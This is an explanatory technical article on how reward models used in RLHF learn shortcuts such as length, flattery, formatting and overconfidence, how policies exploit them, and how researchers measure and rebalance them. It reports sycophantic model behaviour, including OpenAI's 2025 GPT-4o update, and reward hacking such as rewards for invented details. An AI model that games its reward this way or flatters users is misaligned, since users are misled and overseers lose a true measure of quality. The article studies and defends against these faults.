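# Removing Exploitable Shortcuts from Reward Models: Which Generalization Methods Work and How to Test Them

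## How reward models learn shortcuts and policies exploit them

A reward model is a language model adapted to take a prompt and a response and return a number that scores how good the response is. Developers need these scores to train chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, because people cannot rate every answer a model produces in training. Instead, people (or another AI system) compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions are then used in place of their judgement. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model it trains is called the policy.

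A reward model's predictions can be right for poor reasons. If the winning answers in the comparison data tend to be longer, the model can reduce its errors by scoring long answers higher. A policy trained on those scores then writes at length whether or not the extra words help. Other shortcuts that researchers found early are agreement with the user (often called sycophancy) and formatting, such as bold type and bulleted lists.

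### From preference pairs to a score

Each item of training data is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the annotator chose, and the response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden reward $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

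$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

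The training loss doesn't account for why annotators preferred a response. Suppose annotators compare many pairs of one long and one short answer, and choose the long one 60% of the time. A reward model that can only distinguish long answers from short ones minimizes its loss by scoring long answers $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points higher. This gap is small and accurately reflects the data.

### Optimizing against the score

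The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged.

Reinforcement learning does change the policy. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) repeatedly samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

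$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of departure. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal probability of each response is its original probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

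The long answers in the earlier example had a lead of 0.41 points. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an ordinary setting, that lead multiplies the odds of a long answer over a short one by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. A policy that started out writing long answers half the time would, at the optimum, write them more than 98% of the time, even though annotators preferred them only 60% of the time. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, and real reward models respond to much besides length, but the exponential explains why a weak shortcut in the data can dominate a policy.

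Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Reward models are usually tested on how accurately they rank pairs, which can't detect this difference.

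### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that raises the reward score more than it improves the response. Features differ in how much of the score increase reflects better quality.

Some features of a response deserve no reward. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious when the response's expected true quality does not depend on it, given the prompt and all the response's other features. OpenAI's models provided a nearly perfect example when they began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, since a developer can remove a reward for these words without losing anything useful. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, this signal tended to score answers containing one of the two words above other answers to the same problem.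 The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit then spread to responses without that style.

Length, agreement and formatting are harder to handle because each sometimes reflects real quality. A full answer to a difficult question needs to be long, a numbered list suits a recipe but not a letter of condolence, and agreement is right when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares chosen and rejected responses in three public datasets and finds that the chosen ones are somewhat more validating on average, but ties are common and the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate. A repair that makes the reward model ignore such a feature altogether also discards useful information about quality. The repair should instead make the reward for the feature smaller and limit it to cases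 where the feature reflects quality, which is much harder to specify than removing the reward entirely.

### Why optimization finds the errors

Developers test a reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed set of responses that often comes from much the same sources as the training pairs. An optimized policy generates its own responses, which form the policy-induced distribution. Shortcuts cause harm where the two distributions differ.

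*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes the mechanism by dividing each response's features into those that carry the desired traits and those that merely accompany them. When both correlate with annotators' choices, the loss cannot distinguish them, and a model that relies on the accompanying features can do well on test data of the same kind. Its accuracy drops sharply once those features stop correlating with the choices. Image classifiers fail in the same way when they identify an object by its usual background.

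Optimizing a policy against a reward model itself shifts the distribution of responses the reward model must score. Optimization makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those scored highly by mistake, which may be unlike anything in the training set. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. They had seen optimized policies do this, giving very long answers where people would have wanted short ones.

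Unfamiliar responses also seem to hurt reward models more than unfamiliar prompts do. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus et al., 2023) tested a reward model that was 72.3% accurate on English summaries by translating parts of its test data into French, Spanish and German. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy to 70.3%, while translating the responses lowered it to 65.7% and left the model's confidence less well matched to its accuracy. Policy training changes the responses but not the prompts, so it causes the kind of shift that reward models seem to handle worse. However, translation is a crude substitute for the changes a policy makes, and the reward model was small even by 2023 standards.

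### How researchers found the three shortcuts

People who trained models with RLHF had long noticed that outputs grew longer, and mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain came from length. They grouped responses from before and after PPO into length buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or piece of a word) and checked how much the reward rose within each bucket. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset with human labels, the reward rose by 0.82 points in total but only 0.02 within buckets, so factors other than length accounted for 2% of the gain. They accounted for 27% on a set of synthetic conversations and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the starting model already wrote close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

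The paper then replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons by simulated judges, against 58% for PPO with the learned reward. The paper acknowledges that the judges may favour long answers. But keeping the longest of eight samples won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's, so the judges' preference for length cannot be the whole explanation.

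The training data favored longer responses less than these results suggest. In the WebGPT data, the longer response won just 55.7% of the time, yet among several responses to the same prompt, the trained reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues investigated why by tracking individual training pairs. On most pairs, the reward model never became confident either way. When it did, it usually preferred the longer response, as it also did in the great majority of its confident mistakes. The model had learned the easy pairs, in which length predicted the preferred response.

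**Agreement.** In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 human preference pairs for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a regression to see which features predicted the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, as was truthfulness.

The same team tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a plain truthful correction 95% of the time. But the plain corrections offered no explanation, and each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of agreement from the effects of detail and polish. The sycophantic answers usually scored lower than truthful answers that explained the error, though they scored higher 45% of the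 time on the hardest misconceptions. Optimizing with best-of-N sampling reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the team measured, while reinforcement learning increased two.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's offline evaluations had "generally looked good", and none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

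*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of formatting by comparing responses that contained bold type, a list, an emoji or a link with copies that had that one element removed. A neutral judge should pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs, and one open reward model did so in 95.5%.

Very little data was enough to give a reward model a formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data with every response containing a list removed, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, it preferred lists 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs favoring bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Policies learned the bias fastest when the reward model scored their newest answers throughout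 training. One round of this training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as training on a fixed set of answers to 60,000 prompts.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimization continues. Human labels on that scale would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 response pairs, then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

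With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

For best-of-N, the peak therefore lies at $d = a/2b$. The divergence of best-of-N can be calculated without measurement as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve on data up to N = 1,000 and confirmed it at N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores fell more slowly. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence; it acted like stopping early.

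If a proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would still increase the true reward, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in true reward mainly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar responses, which is where shortcuts cause harm. Their curves probably understate the problem because they use a gold reward model in place of human annotators, which leaves out the annotators' mistakes, including their bias toward length and flattery.

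*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length in these methods did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Collecting more comparisons increases the achievable true reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N up to 8,192, fit this well, although a plain logarithm fits about equally well for the smallest proxies. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons should therefore expect a modest improvement and can usefully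 apply only slightly more optimization. The theory assumes that labels follow true quality, at worst with random noise. A systematic bias towards length in the labels would be an additional problem, which more labels of the same kind would not remove.

### Repairs and their possible results

Developers who want to remove a shortcut have four families of training method to choose from:

- Data rebalancing adds, removes or pairs training examples so that the shortcut no longer predicts which response annotators prefer.
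- Group-robust training gives extra weight to the groups of examples on which the reward model does worst, such as pairs in which the shorter answer won.
- Invariance methods penalize the reward model during training for depending on a named feature or on where the data came from.
- Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned reward models into one by averaging their parameters.

A developer who cannot retrain a reward model can edit it instead, for instance by estimating how much a response's length adds to its score and subtracting that amount.

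Any of these repairs can remove the shortcut, so that the feature earns no more reward than it should and the policy's answers get better or at least no worse. A repair can also overcorrect and reverse the shortcut, so that the reward model penalizes agreement with a correct user or long answers that needed their length. Or the policy can replace the shortcut with another one and gain nothing in true quality, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

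Zhang and colleagues found a possible early case of replacement. Another team had fine-tuned an open reward model on data designed to counter several known biases, but not formatting bias. On matched pairs, the original model scored the version with a list higher 68.5% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 84% of the time. But the preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%. Nobody trained policies on the two models to compare their outputs.

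## Measuring which shortcuts a reward model uses

Before and after repairing a reward model, developers should measure every shortcut that might matter, as Zhang and colleagues did for lists and bold type.

### Matched pairs

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why comparing the average rewards of responses with and without a feature is a misleading way to measure a shortcut. Suppose the negative film reviews in a test set also contain more typos. A reward model that penalizes typos will then seem to penalize negativity, even if negativity has no effect on its scores, and a larger test set of the same kind won't correct the error.

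Matched pairs avoid the problem by comparing two versions of the same response. Write $y_i^{+}$ for the version with the feature and $y_i^{-}$ for the version without it. Two statistics summarize the results over $n$ pairs:

$$\text{preference rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{+}) > r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big], \qquad \text{reward gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[r(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big]$$

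The preference rate is easy to compare between models, but it counts a lead of 0.01 points the same as a lead of 5. The reward gap measures the size of the lead, which determines how strongly a policy will respond. However, every reward model has its own scale, so gaps are comparable only after they are converted, for example by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. With only 100 pairs, a preference rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from no preference (50%).

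Language models usually write the pairs, and they often change more than they should. GPT-4o, for example, corrected typos in nearly every response that Reber and colleagues gave it, whatever the instruction. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tell the rewriting model to edit as little as possible, and they avoid features that would require a major rewrite. They also use rewriting models from three companies, since a gap that appears with all of them is unlikely to come from the way one model rewrites. For features such as length, lists and emojis, a developer can check with a few lines of code that the rewrite changed the intended feature. Changes in meaning are harder to catch, so someone has to read a sample of the rewrites.

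### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues correct for rewriting errors by rewriting each response a second time, back to its original state, and comparing the two rewrites. The original drops out of the comparison. If $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that has the feature when $w=1$ and lacks it when $w=0$, the estimated effect for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature} \\[4pt] r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks it} \end{cases}$$

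One test of the double-rewrite method measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not change the score. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions gives a single-rewrite estimate that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, so it is zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite and naive estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

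The method is unbiased under two assumptions. First, the reward is a sum, $r = g(W,Z) + h(\xi)$, where $W$ is the feature, $Z$ is everything the rewriter leaves alone and $\xi$ is everything it might alter by accident. Second, the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both rewriting directions. The expected value of $h(\xi)$ is then the same for both rewrites, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves $g(1,Z) - g(0,Z)$, the effect of the feature.

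These assumptions are reasonable for typos but less so for length. A model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. These errors depend on the direction of the rewrite and do not cancel.

Even so, when Reber and colleagues applied the correction to several leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than the naive comparison gave. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of that comparison. They also examined a reward model built to fix several biases in an earlier one, including length bias. It had improved less on length than the naive comparison implied, and it may have begun to penalize complexity. The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

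The formula has one case for responses with the feature and another for responses without it. A developer should look at the two effects separately before averaging them, because they can differ a lot. They should differ for a partly informative feature like length, since cutting a good long answer removes content, while padding a good short answer adds none.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

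Matched pairs require rewriting responses, so developers often settle for the correlation between reward and length, which they can calculate from any set of scored responses. For the pooled correlation, they combine the responses to all prompts and calculate a single correlation. For the within-prompt correlation, they calculate a correlation among the responses to each prompt, then average the results over prompts.

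The two can disagree completely. Suppose a reward model scores three responses to an easy prompt and three to a hard one:

| Prompt | Shortest response | Middle response | Longest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 words, reward 4 | 200 words, reward 7 | 300 words, reward 10 |
| Hard | 300 words, reward 0 | 400 words, reward 3 | 500 words, reward 6 |

For each prompt, every extra 100 words adds three points to the score, so the within-prompt correlation is 1. But the pooled correlation across the six responses is 0, because the hard prompt has longer responses and lower scores, which offsets the reward for length. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would conclude that the reward model has no length bias, even though best-of-N sampling would pick the longest response every time.

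The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for optimization, because reward differences between prompts don't affect which responses a policy learns to write. In the formula for the optimal policy, adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies both $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the policy does not change. However, the within-prompt correlation can't separate length from quality, since the longer of two natural responses may be better.

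### What five reward models reward

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five open reward models in this way. Three come from Skywork's second series and share a training procedure but start from different language models. One comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the oldest builds on DeBERTa, a much earlier language model.

**Length.** For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or verbose. All five models failed this test, but not in the same direction. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer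 when it was verbose. Several of the newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was verbose. A reader might well prefer a short solution to a school problem, but not a wrong one. This looks like overcorrection, because the developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

The Skywork model built on Llama 8B is one of the models that penalize verbosity in this test. But on the responses in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used benchmark, its scores had a pooled correlation of +0.27 with length. A developer who relied on that correlation would have added a length penalty and made the model's bias against verbosity worse.

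Within prompts, the correlation between length and reward averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, on general instructions with 64 candidate responses each. This is much weaker than the correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured on WebGPT in 2023. If lengths and rewards are roughly normally distributed, choosing the highest-reward response of 64 under a correlation of 0.10 lengthens the output by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

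**Hedging.** A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" is a partly informative feature. According to Fein and colleagues, a good reward model should score a plain correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, a hedged correct answer at least as high as a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. All five models instead scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge. Their accuracy was also 22.6% lower on average when the correct answer contained a hedge, because they often gave a higher score to a wrong answer that sounded sure.

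**Agreement.** To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and recorded how often the model agreed with it.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen 8B) | 24% | 96% |
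| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute (Llama 8B) | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

A repair that lowers the figures in both columns has overcorrected. The DeBERTa model had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion from the user, but picked the correct answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it. Some of its 63% in the left-hand column therefore probably comes from errors that any change to the prompt could cause. The Allen Institute model's results look much more like real deference to the user.

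Fein and colleagues also found biases that few developers would have thought to test. In multiple-choice questions, moving the correct answer to a different position changed the results by 2% to 28%. Rewards also correlated with which language model's writing a response resembled. For ten language models, the researchers measured how much more probable each response was under that model than under the others. The correlations with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Because these correlations were measured across natural responses, some could reflect better answers from a language model rather than bias. A later section covers a repair the researchers tested, which edits the reward model's internal representations.

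### Comparing reward models with people

A preference rate above 50% isn't always a fault, since people may share the preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to judge the same matched pairs as the reward models. They studied length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they built 100 pairs with the double-rewrite method, collected three human judgements per pair and took the majority. They then tested four reward models trained on an open Skywork dataset.

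They call the preference rate for the exaggerated version the skew, and they measure disagreement with people as the miscalibration rate:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{+}) > r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big] - h_i\Big|$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if most people preferred the version with the feature and 0 otherwise. Across the five features, the models had a skew above 60%, and their preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

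The results for individual features show why both numbers are necessary. Skew was highest for structure, at 89.5%, but miscalibration was lowest there, at about 15%, because people liked the structured versions too. A developer who saw only the skew would have started by repairing the least harmful of the five preferences. For vagueness and jargon, miscalibration was above 50%, which is worse than chance. Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement, as they did for sycophancy. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs because they favored flattery in different cases.

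Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that, on the matched pairs, the features had a weak negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) but a clear positive correlation with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

The training data partly explains these preferences. When only one of two responses in the Skywork data was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that the reward models seem to have amplified, much as Singhal and colleagues found for length. The vagueness result may be the least general of the five, because most of the questions used to test it were about language-processing research, where readers have good reason to want specifics. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on similar pairs, and the next section covers the results.

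### Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

All of these tests require someone to think of the feature first, and nobody at OpenAI, for example, would have thought to start by testing for goblins. Several recent methods therefore use a language model to suggest features, then check the suggestions against the reward model's scores.

Wang and colleagues show a language model a set of responses with their rewards and ask which features are more common in the high-scoring ones. They don't mention that they are looking for biases, so that the model doesn't just list well-known ones. They test each suggested feature on matched pairs of responses with and without it, and keep the features that the reward model scores higher but a second language model, acting as judge, rates lower. They then ask for variations on those features and repeat the process. For the Skywork Llama 8B model, the search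 produced 17 candidates, 10 of which held up on new prompts with every model used to rewrite the responses.

The oddest finding was that triple spaces between words raised the reward by 0.91 points in answers to questions about politics. The search had started from typos because one sampled response contained one, but typos lowered the reward, and doubled words lowered it even more. A more worrying finding was that adding invented details to answers about made-up events raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

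A policy won't necessarily exploit every shortcut such a search finds. The gap for triple spaces was 0.41 points, the same as the gap that made long answers dominant in the earlier example. But if the original policy used triple spaces in one response per million, the policy optimized with the same $\beta$ would use them in only about one in 17,000. A policy is more likely to exploit invented details, because language models already produce them often.

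Searches also miss some biases. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, their method found them most reliably if the feature appeared in a fair share of the sampled responses, but not in nearly all of them. The search can't directly find features that never appear in the samples, although repeated variation helps. Developers should therefore sample from the policy they will train, and sample again as it changes.

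**RewardExplainer.** He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. To check an explanation, they add the feature it names to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's reward, and remove the feature from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. They use explanations that pass both checks as good examples in further training. After this training, 38% to 48% of the model's explanations passed both checks, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. More than half still failed, so a developer should treat the explanations as hypotheses to test.

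From 50 response pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, this method found six potential shortcuts:

- padding an answer with repetition
- formal, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- mentioning related topics nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- adding precise-looking confidence figures

The search was not entirely open-ended, since the explainer's training data included two collections of known reward-model exploits.

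He and colleagues then checked whether the findings were useful. They rewrote rejected responses to contain the shortcuts, retrained three reward models to keep ranking these below the preferred responses, and compared the results with retraining on an equal amount of general preference data. One test was RewardHackBench, a set of sound answers paired with flawed ones from *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026). RM-Mistral-7B's score on it rose from 70.2% to 78.7% with the targeted data and to 76.2% with the general data. Across the three models, general data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. The targeted data helped more on a separate benchmark of judging biases, where RM-Mistral-7B gained 5.5 points, compared with 1.1 with general data. Without this comparison, a developer would credit the search with gains that more general data would also have produced.

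**UNMASK.** A feature can predict the labels in a dataset without the trained model using it, so *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests the two separately. A language model proposes features as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text, such as whether it contains "never". The method keeps a feature only if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. A language model then edits the feature out of real examples, and the method uses the code to confirm that the feature is gone and measures whether the trained model's prediction changes. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

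Most of the experiments used text classifiers. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ten features passed the statistical tests. One classifier, BERT, depended on nine of them, and another, RoBERTa, on six. The feature that neither used was one of the strongest in the data, multiplying the odds of its label by ten. In sentiment classification, 13 of the features tested strongly predicted the label, but according to the method, the classifier used none of them as shortcuts.

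Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the statistical stages on *RewardBench 2*, but they didn't test a reward model, so these results describe only the benchmark. In the part that tests whether responses stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest features involved properties such as length and formatting, and they appeared mostly in the rejected responses. A reward model could therefore do well on this part by penalizing long, heavily formatted text. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted the preferred response. This is probably not a shortcut, because refusing is usually the right response to a harmful request.

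The judges in these studies need testing as well, because a search that uses a language model to judge quality can miss any shortcut the judge shares with the reward model. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched for unnamed biases in seven language models acting as judges and reported between 14 and 48 for each. It counts a bias as confirmed if adding it to wrong answers raises the judge's error rate by any amount, so some of these may be due to chance. But adding the biases raised the average error rate of every judge, by 4.5 to 10.8 percentage points.

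### What the benchmarks hold fixed

Benchmarks save developers the work of building their own tests, but a score is only informative about the features that the benchmark controls.

*RewardBench 2* controls very little. It measures general accuracy in six domains, giving the reward model four responses to each prompt. In most domains only one response is correct, so guessing scores 25%. The final score is a plain average over the domains. In the Ties domain, several answers are equally correct. The reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the margin between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. This is a useful addition because a policy can exploit a large spread among equally good answers.

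The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested averaged 70.1% on this benchmark. The Skywork Llama 8B model led the benchmark's ranking in early 2026, even though it gives higher scores to invented details and triple spaces, penalizes verbose correct answers, and favors answers that agree with a wrong user 31% of the time.

*RM-Bench* (2024) pairs a correct response with a subtly wrong one and varies the style of both. In its hard set, the wrong response has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that favors elaborate style will score below the 50% expected by chance. Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models on the hard set and found average accuracies from 44% to 69%. All eight scored above 88% on prompts that call for a refusal, but on ordinary chat, seven of them picked the correct response less than a third of the time.

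RewardHackBench instead varies substance while keeping style as constant as possible. Its 1,203 pairs cover 13 kinds of flaw, including fake authority, missing steps in an argument and removed caveats. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers drafted or revised the good answers and a language model inserted one flaw into each. The flawed versions are on average only 1% longer, so length can't explain the results. The same eight models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs overall. Some did badly on pairs with removed caveats. One scored the good answer higher in only 21% of them, which fits the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found. A low score here is harder to interpret than a matched-pair result because it can also mean that the reward model lacks the legal knowledge to detect the flaw.

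The two benchmarks rank the models differently. An earlier Skywork model scored highest of the eight on RewardHackBench, with 84.1%, but came fifth on the hard set of *RM-Bench*, with 55%. Developers worried about formatting would choose a different reward model than developers worried about missing caveats, so both need the scores for each category.

Some evidence suggests that these scores predict how well reward models perform under optimization. In tests with one policy on code and mathematics problems, reward models with higher *RM-Bench* scores gave larger accuracy gains under best-of-N sampling. But answers to these problems are either right or wrong, and best-of-N can only choose among responses the policy already writes. Training can move a policy to responses that no benchmark contains.

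## Rebalancing the preference data

Developers can rebalance preference data in four ways, and each teaches the reward model to ignore something different:

- Subsampling discards some of the pairs in which, say, the longer response won, until length alone no longer predicts the winner.
- Counterfactual pairs add a feature to a response or remove it. Depending on the label, they teach the reward model that the feature earns nothing or that it is a fault.
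- Responses borrowed from other prompts teach the reward model to ignore whatever a response keeps when it moves to a new prompt, such as its length and formatting.
- Tied pairs contain two equally good responses and teach the reward model to ignore whatever differs between them.

### Subsampling

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs, and in each pair one response is longer and one has more lists. The longer response won in 700 pairs. A developer balances length by keeping all 300 pairs in which the shorter response won and a random 300 of the other 700.

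| The chosen response is | All pairs | After balancing length |
|---|---|---|
| longer, with more lists | 400 | about 171 |
| longer, with fewer lists | 300 | about 129 |
| shorter, with more lists | 240 | 240 |
| shorter, with fewer lists | 60 | 60 |
| Accuracy of "pick the longer" | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy of "pick the one with more lists" | 64% | 69% |

After subsampling, length alone no longer predicts the winner, but lists predict it better than before, which a check of length alone would miss. The winner had more lists in 80% of the pairs where the shorter response won, but in only 57% of the pairs where the longer one won. Lists became more predictive because subsampling raised the share of pairs won by the shorter response from 30% to 50%.

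Balancing removes most of the reward for length, but not all of it. In the balanced data, the response with more lists wins 74% of the time when it is also the longer one, and 65% of the time when it is the shorter one. A reward model that used only these two features would minimize its loss by giving 0.84 points for having more lists and 0.21 points for being longer. On the full data, it would give 0.84 and 1.06. At the $\beta$ of 0.1 used earlier, the remaining 0.21 points still multiply the odds of a long answer by about eight. To bring the reward for length to zero, the developer would have to keep only 35% of the pairs in which the longer response won. The longer response would then win 45% of the remaining pairs, so an even split is the wrong target here.

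Balancing both features at once means keeping 60 pairs of each kind, which discards 76% of the data. A third feature would double the number of kinds to eight, and the rarest would again limit how many pairs of each kind could be kept. Giving rare pairs more weight during training, which the next section covers, avoids discarding data. Neither method measures how much of the original 70% reflected answers that were better because they were longer.

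### Counterfactual pairs

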